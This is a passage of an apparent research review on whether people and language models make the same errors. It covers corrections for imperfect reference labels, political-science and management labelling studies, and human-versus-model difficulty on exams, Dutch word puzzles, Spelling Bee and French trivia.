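If researchers know how often people are wrong, they can try to remove the effect from the score. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, an October 2026 paper on estimating a model's accuracy by checking a sample of its answers, give a standard correction. If the human checker accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

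accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the person in the example accepts an answer when it matches their own label. If the errors are independent, the person accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, or 71% overall. The correction then gives (0.71 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 85%, the model's true accuracy. With the observed 83%, it gives 105%.

When the person and the model share errors, the correction fails because the person accepts far more than 20% of the model's wrong answers. In the example, the person makes the same mistake on 90 of the model's 150 errors and so accepts 60% of them. Under symmetric noise, the corrected accuracy is off by J / a, here 20 percentage points. The researcher can at least tell that this result is wrong, because it is impossible. If the errors were linked only because some items are harder than others, the correction would give about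 91.5%, which looks plausible but is 6.5 points too high.

Choi and colleagues state the independence assumption explicitly when calibrating a model that judges other models' answers. They use human verdicts with known error rates to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. If the overall share of right answers is also known, the share of answers that both the judge and the human accept and the share that only the judge accepts give two equations for the two unknown rates. Suppose the 1,000 items are answers to be judged, half of them right, and the 90 joint errors divide equally between right and wrong answers. If the judge actually accepts 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, the equations give impossible rates of 105% and −5%. If the human error rates are unknown as well, a single human label per answer cannot determine accuracy without further assumptions.

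*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two such corrections on simulated medical data. One recovered the new test's accuracy when its errors were independent of the older test's, but both failed when the errors were clearly correlated. Impossible values also appeared with independent errors when the disease was very rare or very common, so a result of 105% does not prove that the errors are correlated.

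*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example of how large the bias can be even when no values are impossible. The older test detects half of all cases and never gives a false alarm, and the new test detects 80% of all cases. If the tests miss cases independently, the new test detects 80% of the cases the older test found, which matches its true detection rate. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, the new test detects 96% of the cases the older test found, because those cases are easier for both tests.

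### Checking the items on which the labels agree

Having experts review only the disagreements misses errors that the models share with the annotators. Nahum and colleagues had this limitation because they kept the original label wherever it matched the models' combined answer. In the 1,000-item example, the same procedure would send 170 items to an expert, who would correct the labels on the 110 that the model got right and the person got wrong. The model's score would rise from 83% to 94%, further from its true accuracy of 85%, because the 90 errors it shared with the person would still count as correct answers.

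A random sample that includes some of the agreements avoids this. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) develops a correction for statistics computed from model labels, such as how the frequency of abusive comments varies between groups. A model labels every item, people label a random sample of the items, and an expert reviews a random sample of those. The expert may review disagreements more often, but every human-labelled item must have a known, nonzero chance of review. Each reviewed item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The method allows the human labels to be biased and their errors to be correlated with one another and with the model's errors.

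Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data in which some items were hard for both people and machines. The method's confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the human labels carried useful information, its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than the error from using the expert labels alone. The method defines the truth as the label the expert would give, so it cannot remove mistakes that the expert shares with the model.

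The same principle works for measuring accuracy. In the example, an expert could review all 170 disagreements and a random tenth of the 830 agreements. Among those 83 agreements, the expert would find about 9 joint errors, which implies about 90 among all 830. These 253 expert labels would give an estimated accuracy of 85%, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points.

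## Studies in which people and models follow the same labelling instructions

In a paper last updated in October 2026, Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same texts and the same written instructions for 14 tasks from published political science articles. Each task asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security issue or whether a speech in the British Parliament uses emotive language.

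For each task, the researchers drew 100 texts at random and prepared a codebook, which defines the categories and gives the rules for assigning them. Thirteen models labelled the texts, from the small Mistral 7B of 2024 to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The researchers, three doctoral students with training in political science, were also the human coders. They worked separately and never discussed difficult texts, since that would have given them information the models lacked.

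The models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the twelve models other than Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed less, their alpha averaged 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

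### Texts that divide people also divide models

To find out which texts caused the disagreement behind these averages, Nakamura and colleagues set aside each of the three coders in turn, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and checked how often each model matched the coder set aside. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

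The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the coders. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, which is twice the share of models answering yes multiplied by the share answering no. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they did not. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. One dissenter among 13 models gives 0.14 and two give 0.26, so the averages for texts that divided the coders are about what two dissenting models would give.

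Individual models were also less stable on the texts that had divided the coders. Seven models with publicly available weights labelled the texts using 64 versions of the prompt, and the wording affected the labels of six of them more on those texts than on the others. The pattern was weaker when the models received the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that had divided the coders and 11% of the others, but four of the seven models showed no clear difference.

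Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts where the models disagreed. The researchers recruited 165 Americans, who each labelled 20 texts from one task, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half texts on which they agreed least. Gini impurity among the crowd workers was 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed and 0.38 on the texts where they did not. The models agreed with the three coders more than the crowd workers did, with an average alpha of 0.33 against 0.20, and did so on 11 of the 14 tasks.

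Expertise made little difference. For two of the tasks, five political scientists with doctorates and relevant research experience labelled the same 20 texts as the crowd workers. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Agreement among the three coders fell by the same amount. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the coders did not disagree mainly because they knew too little about the subject.

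One weakness of the design is that the researchers drafted the codebooks from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models they tested. They therefore repeated the analysis on three other studies with codebooks by other researchers. The models again disagreed more on texts that divided the three coders. Two of these studies also had separate labels from several of the original annotators. The models disagreed more on texts that had divided those annotators, although in one study the difference was not quite statistically significant.

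### Whether the pattern shows shared mistakes

Nakamura and colleagues don't assume that any label is correct, so they cannot count errors. Their results show that people and models disagree on the same texts, which could happen without any shared mistakes.

Suppose every text has a right answer, and that 80 of every 100 texts are clear and each person labels them correctly 97% of the time. The other 20 are so hard that people guess. Suppose also that everyone's errors are independent within each kind of text. The table compares the observed results with what two imaginary models would produce.

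| | Match with the third coder when the other two agree | Match with the third coder when the other two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average of the 13 models, more reliable tasks | 89% | 66% |
| Imaginary model with the same abilities as the people | 89% | 64% |
| Imaginary model that never makes a mistake | 91% | 65% |

A model that finds the same texts hard as people do, but shares none of their misconceptions, would show almost exactly the observed drop in agreement, and so would a perfect model. When two coders disagree, the text is probably hard, so the third coder is probably guessing, and even a perfect model will match a guess only half the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models found these texts difficult.

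The same problem affects a larger study. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared about 75,000 labels from three models with those of individual annotators. The labels recorded whether comments were toxic or offensive and whether emails were polite. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model would match any one of them, while their gender, race and education mattered little. But as Brown and colleagues point out, a model can match fewer annotators when they are divided. If four of eight annotators call a comment toxic, any yes-or-no label will match exactly four of them.

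Disagreement among the models is better evidence of shared difficulty. Models that never made mistakes would never disagree on a text with one right answer, however much people struggled with it. The higher Gini impurity on texts that divided the coders therefore shows that the models were less certain about them too. However, it averaged 0.25 on these texts, compared with about 0.33 if the models had guessed on hard texts as the people in the example do. The models tended to favour the same label, either because they recognised the right answer or because they shared a misreading.

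Agreement alone cannot show whether people and models make the same mistakes. Suppose four in five annotators, people and models alike, answer yes to a certain text. If the correct answer is yes, one in five made a mistake, but if it is no, four in five made the same mistake. The level of agreement is identical in both cases. Even a text that everyone misreads in the same way would count as clear, because everyone gives the same answer.

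We can roughly count errors by treating the majority label of the three coders as correct. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them and so is always in the majority. The models therefore matched the majority on about 66% of the texts that had one dissenting coder. The published figures for the more reliable tasks imply that the models matched about 93% of the labels on which all three coders agreed. By this standard, the models were wrong on about 34% of the texts that one coder got wrong and about 7% of the rest.

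The overlap is large, but it could arise because some texts are harder to label than others, as in the example. If a text has two defensible readings, neither the dissenting coder nor a model that gives the same label as that coder has made a mistake.

### Vague instructions as a common cause

Many of the disputed texts are easy to understand but hard to label under the instructions. In one, a speaker from the Maldives tells the United Nations that climate change threatens the survival of the country's people. The speech does not mention armies, conflict or the Security Council, so whether it treats climate change as a security issue depends on whether a threat to survival counts as one. In another, a British minister thanks a colleague and praises her campaign, which could be emotive language or ordinary parliamentary courtesy.

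Nakamura and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from six general features of a text, including its length, rare words, negation and hedging. The coders disagreed more often on longer texts, but none of the features clearly predicted disagreement among the models. The researchers suspect that ambiguity depends mostly on how a particular text relates to the category boundaries.

If the rules are the problem, clearer rules should help both people and models. The researchers tested this on one task, identifying passages about an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with more precise definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also came closer to the coders, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did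 worse with the longer instructions.

The coders' improvement is hard to interpret because they wrote the new rules and had already labelled the same texts once. The models and crowd workers had neither advantage. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to the old or the new codebook. Gini impurity was 0.42 among workers using the old codebook and 0.29 among those using the new one. Agreement with the three coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, but the two groups had only 10 and 12 workers, so that difference could be due to chance.

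Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect on six tasks from management research, such as sorting business proposals and detecting breakdowns in customer-service conversations. For each task, three research assistants labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements and relabelled until they agreed well, then wrote guidelines. GPT-4o's agreement with the assistants was 0.1 to 0.5 higher on Cohen's kappa with these guidelines than with ones adapted from earlier research. The comparison favours the new guidelines because the assistants' labels follow them too, so even a model that applied the older ones perfectly would disagree with the assistants wherever the two versions differ. Still, the size of the gain suggests that much of the apparent model error comes from following a different rule.

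Clearer instructions cannot remove all ambiguity. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote a better codebook for the climate task and reviewed 200 passages, they still judged 24 of them ambiguous.

Higher agreement also does not guarantee better labels. A codebook could tell annotators to answer no whenever they are unsure. People and models would then agree more, but they would all be wrong on the unclear items where the concept applies, and these errors could go unnoticed because the labels match.

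### Models and less-trained annotators

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments comes closer to showing shared mistakes. Models and people classified what a speaker in a customer-service conversation intended, such as asking a factual question, giving a command or complaining. An utterance could belong to several categories. The researchers compared the models with two groups of three research assistants. The group they call "experts" were undergraduates who had helped to develop the guidelines, while the group they call "crowd workers" received only the finished document.

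The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.61, while the less-trained assistants reached only 0.23. Most of the models agreed more with the less-trained assistants than with the experts. If everyone's errors were independent, the models should agree more with the experts, because inconsistent labels are harder to match. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models and the less-trained assistants tended to make the same mistakes.

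This interpretation is reasonable, but it assumes the experts' labels are correct. The experts had settled doubtful cases together over several rounds, and they may have remembered decisions that never reached the written guidelines. The models and the other assistants had only the guidelines. If these allowed two readings and the experts had privately settled on one, the other annotators could all choose the alternative without misunderstanding anything. For a researcher who wants the experts' interpretation, those labels are still wrong, and comparing the less-trained assistants' labels with the models' would be a poor way to find the errors.

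The result also depended on the task. When judging whether a product description conveyed a sense of connectedness, the models agreed more with the experts than with the less-trained assistants. Across all six tasks, models with a kappa of at least 0.5 with both groups almost always agreed with the experts at least as well as with the assistants. Shared departures from the experts' labels may therefore matter most on tasks where models do badly.

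Cheng and colleagues' estimates of J, which were mostly close to zero, don't contradict this result. They calculated J against the experts' labels, so the estimates can't show whether models shared mistakes with the less-trained assistants.

The estimate of J for dialogue intent is also less reassuring than the researchers' summary suggests. They count it among four tasks with values within 0.01 of zero, but their table gives −0.074 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That figure assumes that the model was right on 68% of all 195 utterances, as it was on the 84 where the experts were unanimous. J would be positive if the model's accuracy on all 195 were below about 58%, which would mean it was right on fewer than about 56 of the other 111. It matched the experts' majority label on only about 31 of those, so a positive J is quite plausible. The researchers describe the sizes of their estimates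 as conservative upper limits, but a method that understates J can make a positive value look like zero or negative.

### Dividing a model's errors between the task and the model

The error decomposition of Xu and colleagues assumes that difficult tasks cause errors in both people and models. It attributes a share *h*/(*h* + *m*) of a model's errors to the task, where *h* and *m* are the overall error rates of people and the model. The method was designed for ordered scales and treats two kinds of error separately. Boundary errors are one step from the gold label and may reflect only a slightly different idea of where one category ends, while conceptual errors are two or more steps away.

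The researchers tried the method on four education tasks: placing learning objectives on a six-level scale, classifying a tutor's moves in a mathematics dialogue, rating how well a teacher built on a student's remark, and rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items per task. Two education graduate students labelled up to 40 of those items per task, and the main results use 20. Afterwards, both students ranked the tasks by how clear the categories seemed. They had made more errors of the corresponding kind on the tasks they found less clear.

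GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Estimated task-driven error differed by less than 1% between the two models, so nearly all of the improvement counted as a reduction in model-specific error. Changing the prompt also left task-driven error largely unchanged. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts have little effect on errors that come from ambiguity in the task.

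Much of this stability follows from the formula. The table shows the result for people with a 20% error rate and models of increasing accuracy.

| Model's error rate | Part attributed to the task | Part attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3 points | 26.7 points |
| 30% | 12 points | 18 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

When the model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, the task-driven part falls by only 3.3 points, regardless of which errors the model stops making. When the human and model error rates are equal, the formula attributes to the model three quarters of any small improvement in its error rate. The task-driven part falls even less when people make fewer errors. With a human error rate of 10%, it falls by only 0.8 points when the model's error rate drops from 30% to 20%.

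The formula uses only overall error rates, so it cannot show whether people and the model mislabelled the same items. It also caps the task-driven part at the human error rate, *h*, even though a vague instruction might mislead a model far more often than a person.

The graduate students labelled some of the same items as the models, so the researchers could have counted the items that both got wrong, but the samples were too small for a precise answer. With 40 items and error rates of 20%, chance alone would produce between one and two joint errors per task. A larger sample would show whether the better model had fixed mostly errors that people did not share, as the conclusion implies.

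### When human agreement does not predict model performance

Evidence from school tests seems to contradict the idea that people and models find the same items difficult. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. It measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more heavily than small ones.

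Hardy found no relationship between how well human scorers agreed with each other on a question and how well models matched the human scores. The main estimate was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions on which people agreed most were among the hardest for models. The models did worse on questions about reading passages than on science questions, even after Hardy allowed for differences in human agreement.

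Hardy's analysis compares error rates on whole questions, each with a large set of answers, so it cannot show whether people and models misjudge the same answers. Suppose people misjudge 5% of the answers to one question and 15% of the answers to another, while a model misjudges 20% of the answers to both. Human and model error rates are unrelated across the two questions, but the model could still be wrong on every answer that people misjudge, or on none of them.

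The same limit applies to Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models agree more with people on tasks where people agree more with one another. That finding compares whole tasks, and only their analysis of individual texts helps show whether models and people make mistakes on the same items. Still, the two comparisons of whole tasks or questions give different results, and one reason may be that the kinds of text differ. Hardy argues that human scorers disagree because a scoring guide is vague, while models struggle with children's phonetic spelling and unusual wording, which an adult can often decipher. Only the model would make errors of that sort, and a human scorer could catch them.

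The choice of models may also matter, because Hardy combines prompt-only models with models trained on human scores and includes many older systems. The interval rules out a close relationship between human and model agreement, but with only ten questions it can't rule out a weak one.

### Different passages, both correctly marked

In the studies described so far, every annotator labels the same fixed items. Some tasks also require annotators to find the relevant stretches of text, called spans, and assign each one to a category. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared people and six models on three such tasks: marking errors in texts generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

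On the generated texts, which included weather forecasts and football reports, several models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators were crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test.

Kasner and colleagues then examined 216 of the models' annotations from the generated texts and the propaganda task, without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 49.5% to be correct. Measured in characters, these correct annotations had only a 24% overlap with human annotations when the category also had to match, and 51% when categories were ignored. Human annotators had therefore not marked about half of the text that the models marked correctly, and had given much of the rest a different category.

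To see whether the people had done better than the models, the researchers examined 108 human annotations of the generated texts by the same method. They judged 45% correct, a share similar to the models'. Each annotation had only one judge, so these percentages are approximate.

Grading the models against the human annotations would therefore have understated the models' accuracy. On this kind of task, a model can be a useful second annotator even when its agreement with people is low, because it finds problems they miss. Kasner and colleagues did not report how often people and models wrongly marked the same passage.

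The analysis also shows some causes of the models' errors. The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, or flagged harmless details such as a rounded number. More detailed guidelines could prevent many of these errors. In other cases, a model misread the data, for instance by reporting wind-speed measurements as missing when they were present.

### False overlap

Human and model errors can also coincide when crowd workers ask a chatbot for the answers, because the comparison is then partly between models. Kasner and colleagues warn that this may become more common.

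Even moderate copying would greatly increase the number of joint errors. In the 1,000-item example, a person with 200 errors and a model with 150 would have an expected 30 joint errors if they worked independently. If the person instead copied the model's answer on a random 200 items, the expected number would rise to 54. The person would also make slightly fewer errors, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the copying.

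To guard against crowd workers using chatbots, Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their survey and checked for automated responses in several ways. When they removed the nine respondents with suspicious answers or low scores on a bot test, the results they could recalculate hardly changed. On texts where the models agreed almost perfectly with one another, the crowd workers matched the models only 68% of the time, while the three specialist coders matched them 96% of the time. If most crowd workers had used a chatbot, they would have matched the models much more often.

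Models can also copy from human annotators. Researchers often publish their human labels online, where AI developers collect text for training. A model that has memorised the labels will reproduce the annotators' mistakes along with their correct answers.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro had memorised data from a public collection of tweets about academic papers, which models had to classify as critical or not. It reached a kappa of 0.76 with the published labels, while the other eleven models scored between 0.47 and 0.58, and it had no comparable lead on the other eight tasks. The researchers had no direct evidence of memorisation, and the model may simply have been better at this task.

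New labels offer some protection against memorisation. Kasner and colleagues generated new texts for one of their three tasks, so no published annotations of them existed. Nakamura and colleagues relabelled existing texts, so the models could have seen the texts in training but probably not the new labels. For a public collection, new annotators could relabel a sample without seeing the published labels. If a model still matches the old labels where the new annotators agree that they are wrong, it has probably either memorised them or made the same mistake as the original annotators. Testing it on similar texts that have never had public labels would help to separate these explanations, because a model that had only memorised the old labels would match human labels less often there.

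## Whether people and models miss the same questions on tests with known answers

Exam questions and puzzles come with an answer key, so researchers can count errors without treating human labels as the standard. In the studies of shared labelling instructions, nobody knew whether the majority was right. Tests also offer large human samples, because examination boards and newspapers already record how many people get each question right.

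These tests measure how well people and models answer questions, but a human supervisor of an AI system mostly judges answers that someone else has given. For example, one Dutch puzzle asks for a word that fits three clues: a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, the Dutch word for a lawyer, the name of the drink and the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat. A person who couldn't think of the word can still check it against the clues in seconds. Seeing a proposed answer to a trivia question helps much less, because someone who doesn't know the fact can't confirm it either. A test may therefore overstate how many errors a person and a model would share as judges, especially when answers are hard to find but easy to check.

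### Puzzles that defeat people and models

The *advocaat* puzzle comes from a collection that van Noord and Voors (2026) published in *The Shared Word*. Nine native speakers attempted the 200 test puzzles, with three people answering each one. They were right 54% of the time, and all three missed 43 of the puzzles.

The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, solved 88.8% of the puzzles. It solved 72.5% of the 43 that all three people missed, 90.4% of those that one person got right, 93.4% of those that two got right and 95.3% of those that all three got right. Van Noord and Voors read through the 43 puzzles but couldn't find a single reason for the model's success on them.

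We can use these figures to estimate how many of the 200 puzzles both a model and an average person would miss. An average person would miss 92. The values in the table are not whole numbers because the published accuracies are averages over six orderings of the clues.

| Model | Accuracy | Model's misses | Joint misses | Share of the person's misses that the model shares | Share of the model's misses that the person shares |
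|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 121.4 | 65.1 | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 81.7 | 50.7 | 55% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 22.5 | 16.0 | 17% | 71% |

As models improve, they inevitably share fewer of the person's misses, since a model that misses 22 puzzles can share at most 22 of the person's 92. But a larger percentage of the models' remaining misses are ones the person makes too. If the errors were unrelated, the last column would be 46% for every model, the person's own error rate. It is already higher than that for Gemma, and it is 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

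The two columns matter for different uses. GPT-5.6 Sol gets most of the person's misses right, so it would be a poor simulation of a Dutch puzzle solver but a good checker of that person's answers. A person who tried to catch the model's 22 mistakes by solving the puzzles independently would do badly, because they would miss about 16 of the same puzzles. Error consistency, the kappa statistic, does not show this pattern. It falls from about 0.27 for GPT-4.1 to 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is much further from the person's.

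Familiarity explains part of the overlap. Both people and models did better when the answer was a common word in Dutch newspapers and when many people had viewed the related Wikipedia pages. Some misses were blanks rather than wrong answers. The better of the two people who attempted every puzzle left 47 blank, more than half of their misses. When the model missed, it usually proposed a word that fitted one or two of the clues.

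The answer key also had errors. In one run, it marked 28 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers wrong, but three of them fitted all the clues. For the person with 47 blanks, the same was true of only one answer in 79. Van Noord and Voors added the missing answers to the key and rescored everyone. A faulty key matters more for a strong model because it accounts for a larger share of the model's few apparent errors.

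### Whether models find the same questions hard

A larger body of evidence comes from comparing how difficult whole sets of questions are for models and for people. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of several standard tests. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each respondent has one ability and each question has one difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them.

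They then compared the estimates with measures meant to reflect difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and question length. Most of the rank correlations were below 0.3, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on a set of competition problems, but a negative correlation on a broad test of academic knowledge.

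One question for eight-year-olds asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of science questions for the models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A wrong answer key could make an easy question look this hard, so Kordi and colleagues checked samples of the hardest questions. They found few faults. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, for example, the answer key was wrong for five questions, less than 4% of the group.

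The human measures are a bigger problem, because none of them records how often people get a question wrong. School grade shows when children are expected to learn something, but most 13-year-olds may find a question for their age easy, and many adults may get a question for eight-year-olds wrong. Long questions can be simple, and experts can misjudge what beginners find hard. The weak correlations show that these measures predict model errors poorly, but people and models could still be missing the same questions.

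In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used results from real test-takers instead. Their questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, the American college admission test. More than 300 students had answered each medical question. The researchers used the answers of 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, to estimate how hard the questions were for models.

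| Test | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solve | Easiest third for people: share that most models miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are still weak, but the last column shows that the models as a group almost never failed on questions that people found easy. So when only one of the two groups missed a question on these exams, it was nearly always the people.

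The correlations are also weak because the models found many of the questions easy. About three quarters of the medical questions were each solved by more than 90% of the models, which left little variation in model difficulty to compare with human difficulty. The reading test had more variation. Outside the third of its questions that people found hardest, about 42% were each solved by more than 90% of the models, nearly twice the share within that third. People and models do have trouble with some of the same reading questions, even though the overall correlation is only 0.31.

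### Weaker models as a guide to human difficulty

There is some evidence that weaker models better track which questions people find difficult, as we would expect if high accuracy hides the overlap in mistakes. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had models simulate classrooms of American students with different levels of ability answering questions from a national mathematics test. The simulated results correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with real students' success rates. Gemma models were worse at mathematics than the Llama and Qwen models but gave better predictions.

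Role-play did not work as well for Li and colleagues. When they told models to answer as a weak student, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Model strength may not fully explain the difference, because the two studies used different tests and methods. Still, a model that can answer a question correctly seems to have trouble making a student's mistake on request.

A small study of analogies between stories suggests the same. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on 18 problems. Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate, at 85%, but its accuracy on individual problems correlated least with human accuracy. Only GPT-4o-mini, which scored 70%, had a statistically significant correlation with people (0.53). With 18 problems and several comparisons, that result could easily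 be due to chance. The researchers also point out that scores close to the maximum leave little variation to correlate.

These results are a reason to simulate human supervisors with a model whose accuracy is close to theirs. But similar accuracy is not enough, because a weak model can still fail on questions that people find easy.

### Words that people find and models overlook

The clearest examples of such failures come from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 puzzles, in 39 combinations of model and settings. They compared the results with those of 10,000 human players per puzzle.

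Words that were harder for people were also somewhat harder for models, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But the models often missed some very common words. On average, 91.1% of players found "data", while the models missed it in 93.8% of attempts. For "toon", 91.9% of players found it and the models missed it in 92.3% of attempts. Most players also found "papa", "ammo" and "momma", which the models usually missed.

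Most of the 39 combinations used Qwen3 models, which did much worse overall than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the averages could mainly reflect weak models. But the two stronger models also missed the word "data" in most of their attempts. It was an answer in five puzzles, and the models found it in only 12 of 195 attempts. Even if the two stronger models accounted for all 12, they missed it in 33 of their 45 attempts.

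These misses are failures to produce a word, since any of these models would recognise "data" as English. None used a forbidden letter in its final answer. Tuck and Verma suggest that models miss words with unusual spelling patterns because they rely on which letter sequences are probable in ordinary text, but they did not test this. Word length also affected the models far more than people. People's success rate was 1.3 times higher on four-letter words than on words of seven or more letters, while the smallest model's was over 70 times higher.

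The human players had an advantage because they could consult hints showing how many words remained for each starting letter and length. Both models from the leading companies were also smaller, cheaper versions. The examples are the most extreme cases from about 2,000 different words. Still, a person could easily catch these omissions, and a second model might well repeat them. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people about which words were hard, although this comparison is rough because one measure covers whole puzzles and the other covers single words.

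### Facts that models have not learned

Models can also lack knowledge that many people pick up from daily life. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 four-choice French quiz questions. The models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on popular culture. Their average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones.

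The researchers then gave five French-speaking colleagues the questions from the six topics on which the models did best and the six on which they did worst. The models did better than the people on the first group, which included city nicknames and Alan Turing. The people did better on the second, which included French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe. Human accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. On their worst topics, the models stayed close to 25%, the score from random guessing, at every difficulty level.

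Mosolova and Seddah conclude that when a model is unfamiliar with a topic, it cannot answer even the easy questions. A person who knows little about cheese will still recognise the famous ones. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of topics produces part of the pattern. If a model's average on a topic is close to chance, its scores on the beginner, intermediate and expert questions must nearly all be close to chance too. The researchers did not select topics on the basis that people did badly on them, and on such topics people's scores might also be flat across the three levels.

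All 30 models missed 362 of the questions, including one about the colour of the label on a Belgian beer. If every model had guessed at random, all 30 would have missed only one or two of the same questions. The models must therefore have favoured wrong answers on many of the 362, unless the answer key was wrong, which the researchers did not check independently. Adding more models would not help with questions like these, but a person who knows the subject might.

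Web search can narrow such gaps. When Mosolova and Seddah gave Qwen3.5-9B a web search tool, its accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 51% to 63%. How much a person's mistakes overlap with a model's therefore depends on the tools each can use as well as on what each knows.

### Several skills instead of one scale

A single scale of difficulty can't describe a person who knows cheese and a model that knows city nicknames. On one scale, the more able respondent has the better chance on every question. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, developed a method called CAIMIRA that gives each respondent several skills. The chance that respondent *i* answers question *j* correctly is

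P(correct) = σ( Σₖ rⱼₖ (sᵢₖ − dⱼₖ) )

Here *s* is the respondent's level on skill *k*, *d* is how much of that skill the question demands, and *r* is how much the skill matters for the question. The *r* values for a question add up to 1. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50%.

For example, suppose a person has a level of 2 at interpreting indirect clues and 0 at recalling historical events, a model has the opposite levels, and all the demands are 0. On a question that depends 90% on indirect clues and 10% on history, the person has an 86% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 55% chance. If the weights are reversed, the person has a 55% chance and the model has an 86% chance. On a single scale, the two would have to be rated as equally able, so they would have the same chance as each other on each question.

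Gor and colleagues applied the method to 155 experienced quiz players and about 70 AI systems, using 3,042 items from a quiz game that reveals its clues one at a time. Five skills were enough to describe the results. People did better on questions that described something, such as a character in a novel, indirectly and without naming people or places. Large models did better on questions about historical events, for instance when asked to identify a man from how and where he died.

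The comparison has limits. Few players had answered many questions, so the researchers combined some players into groups and used each group's majority vote. The questions had also been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

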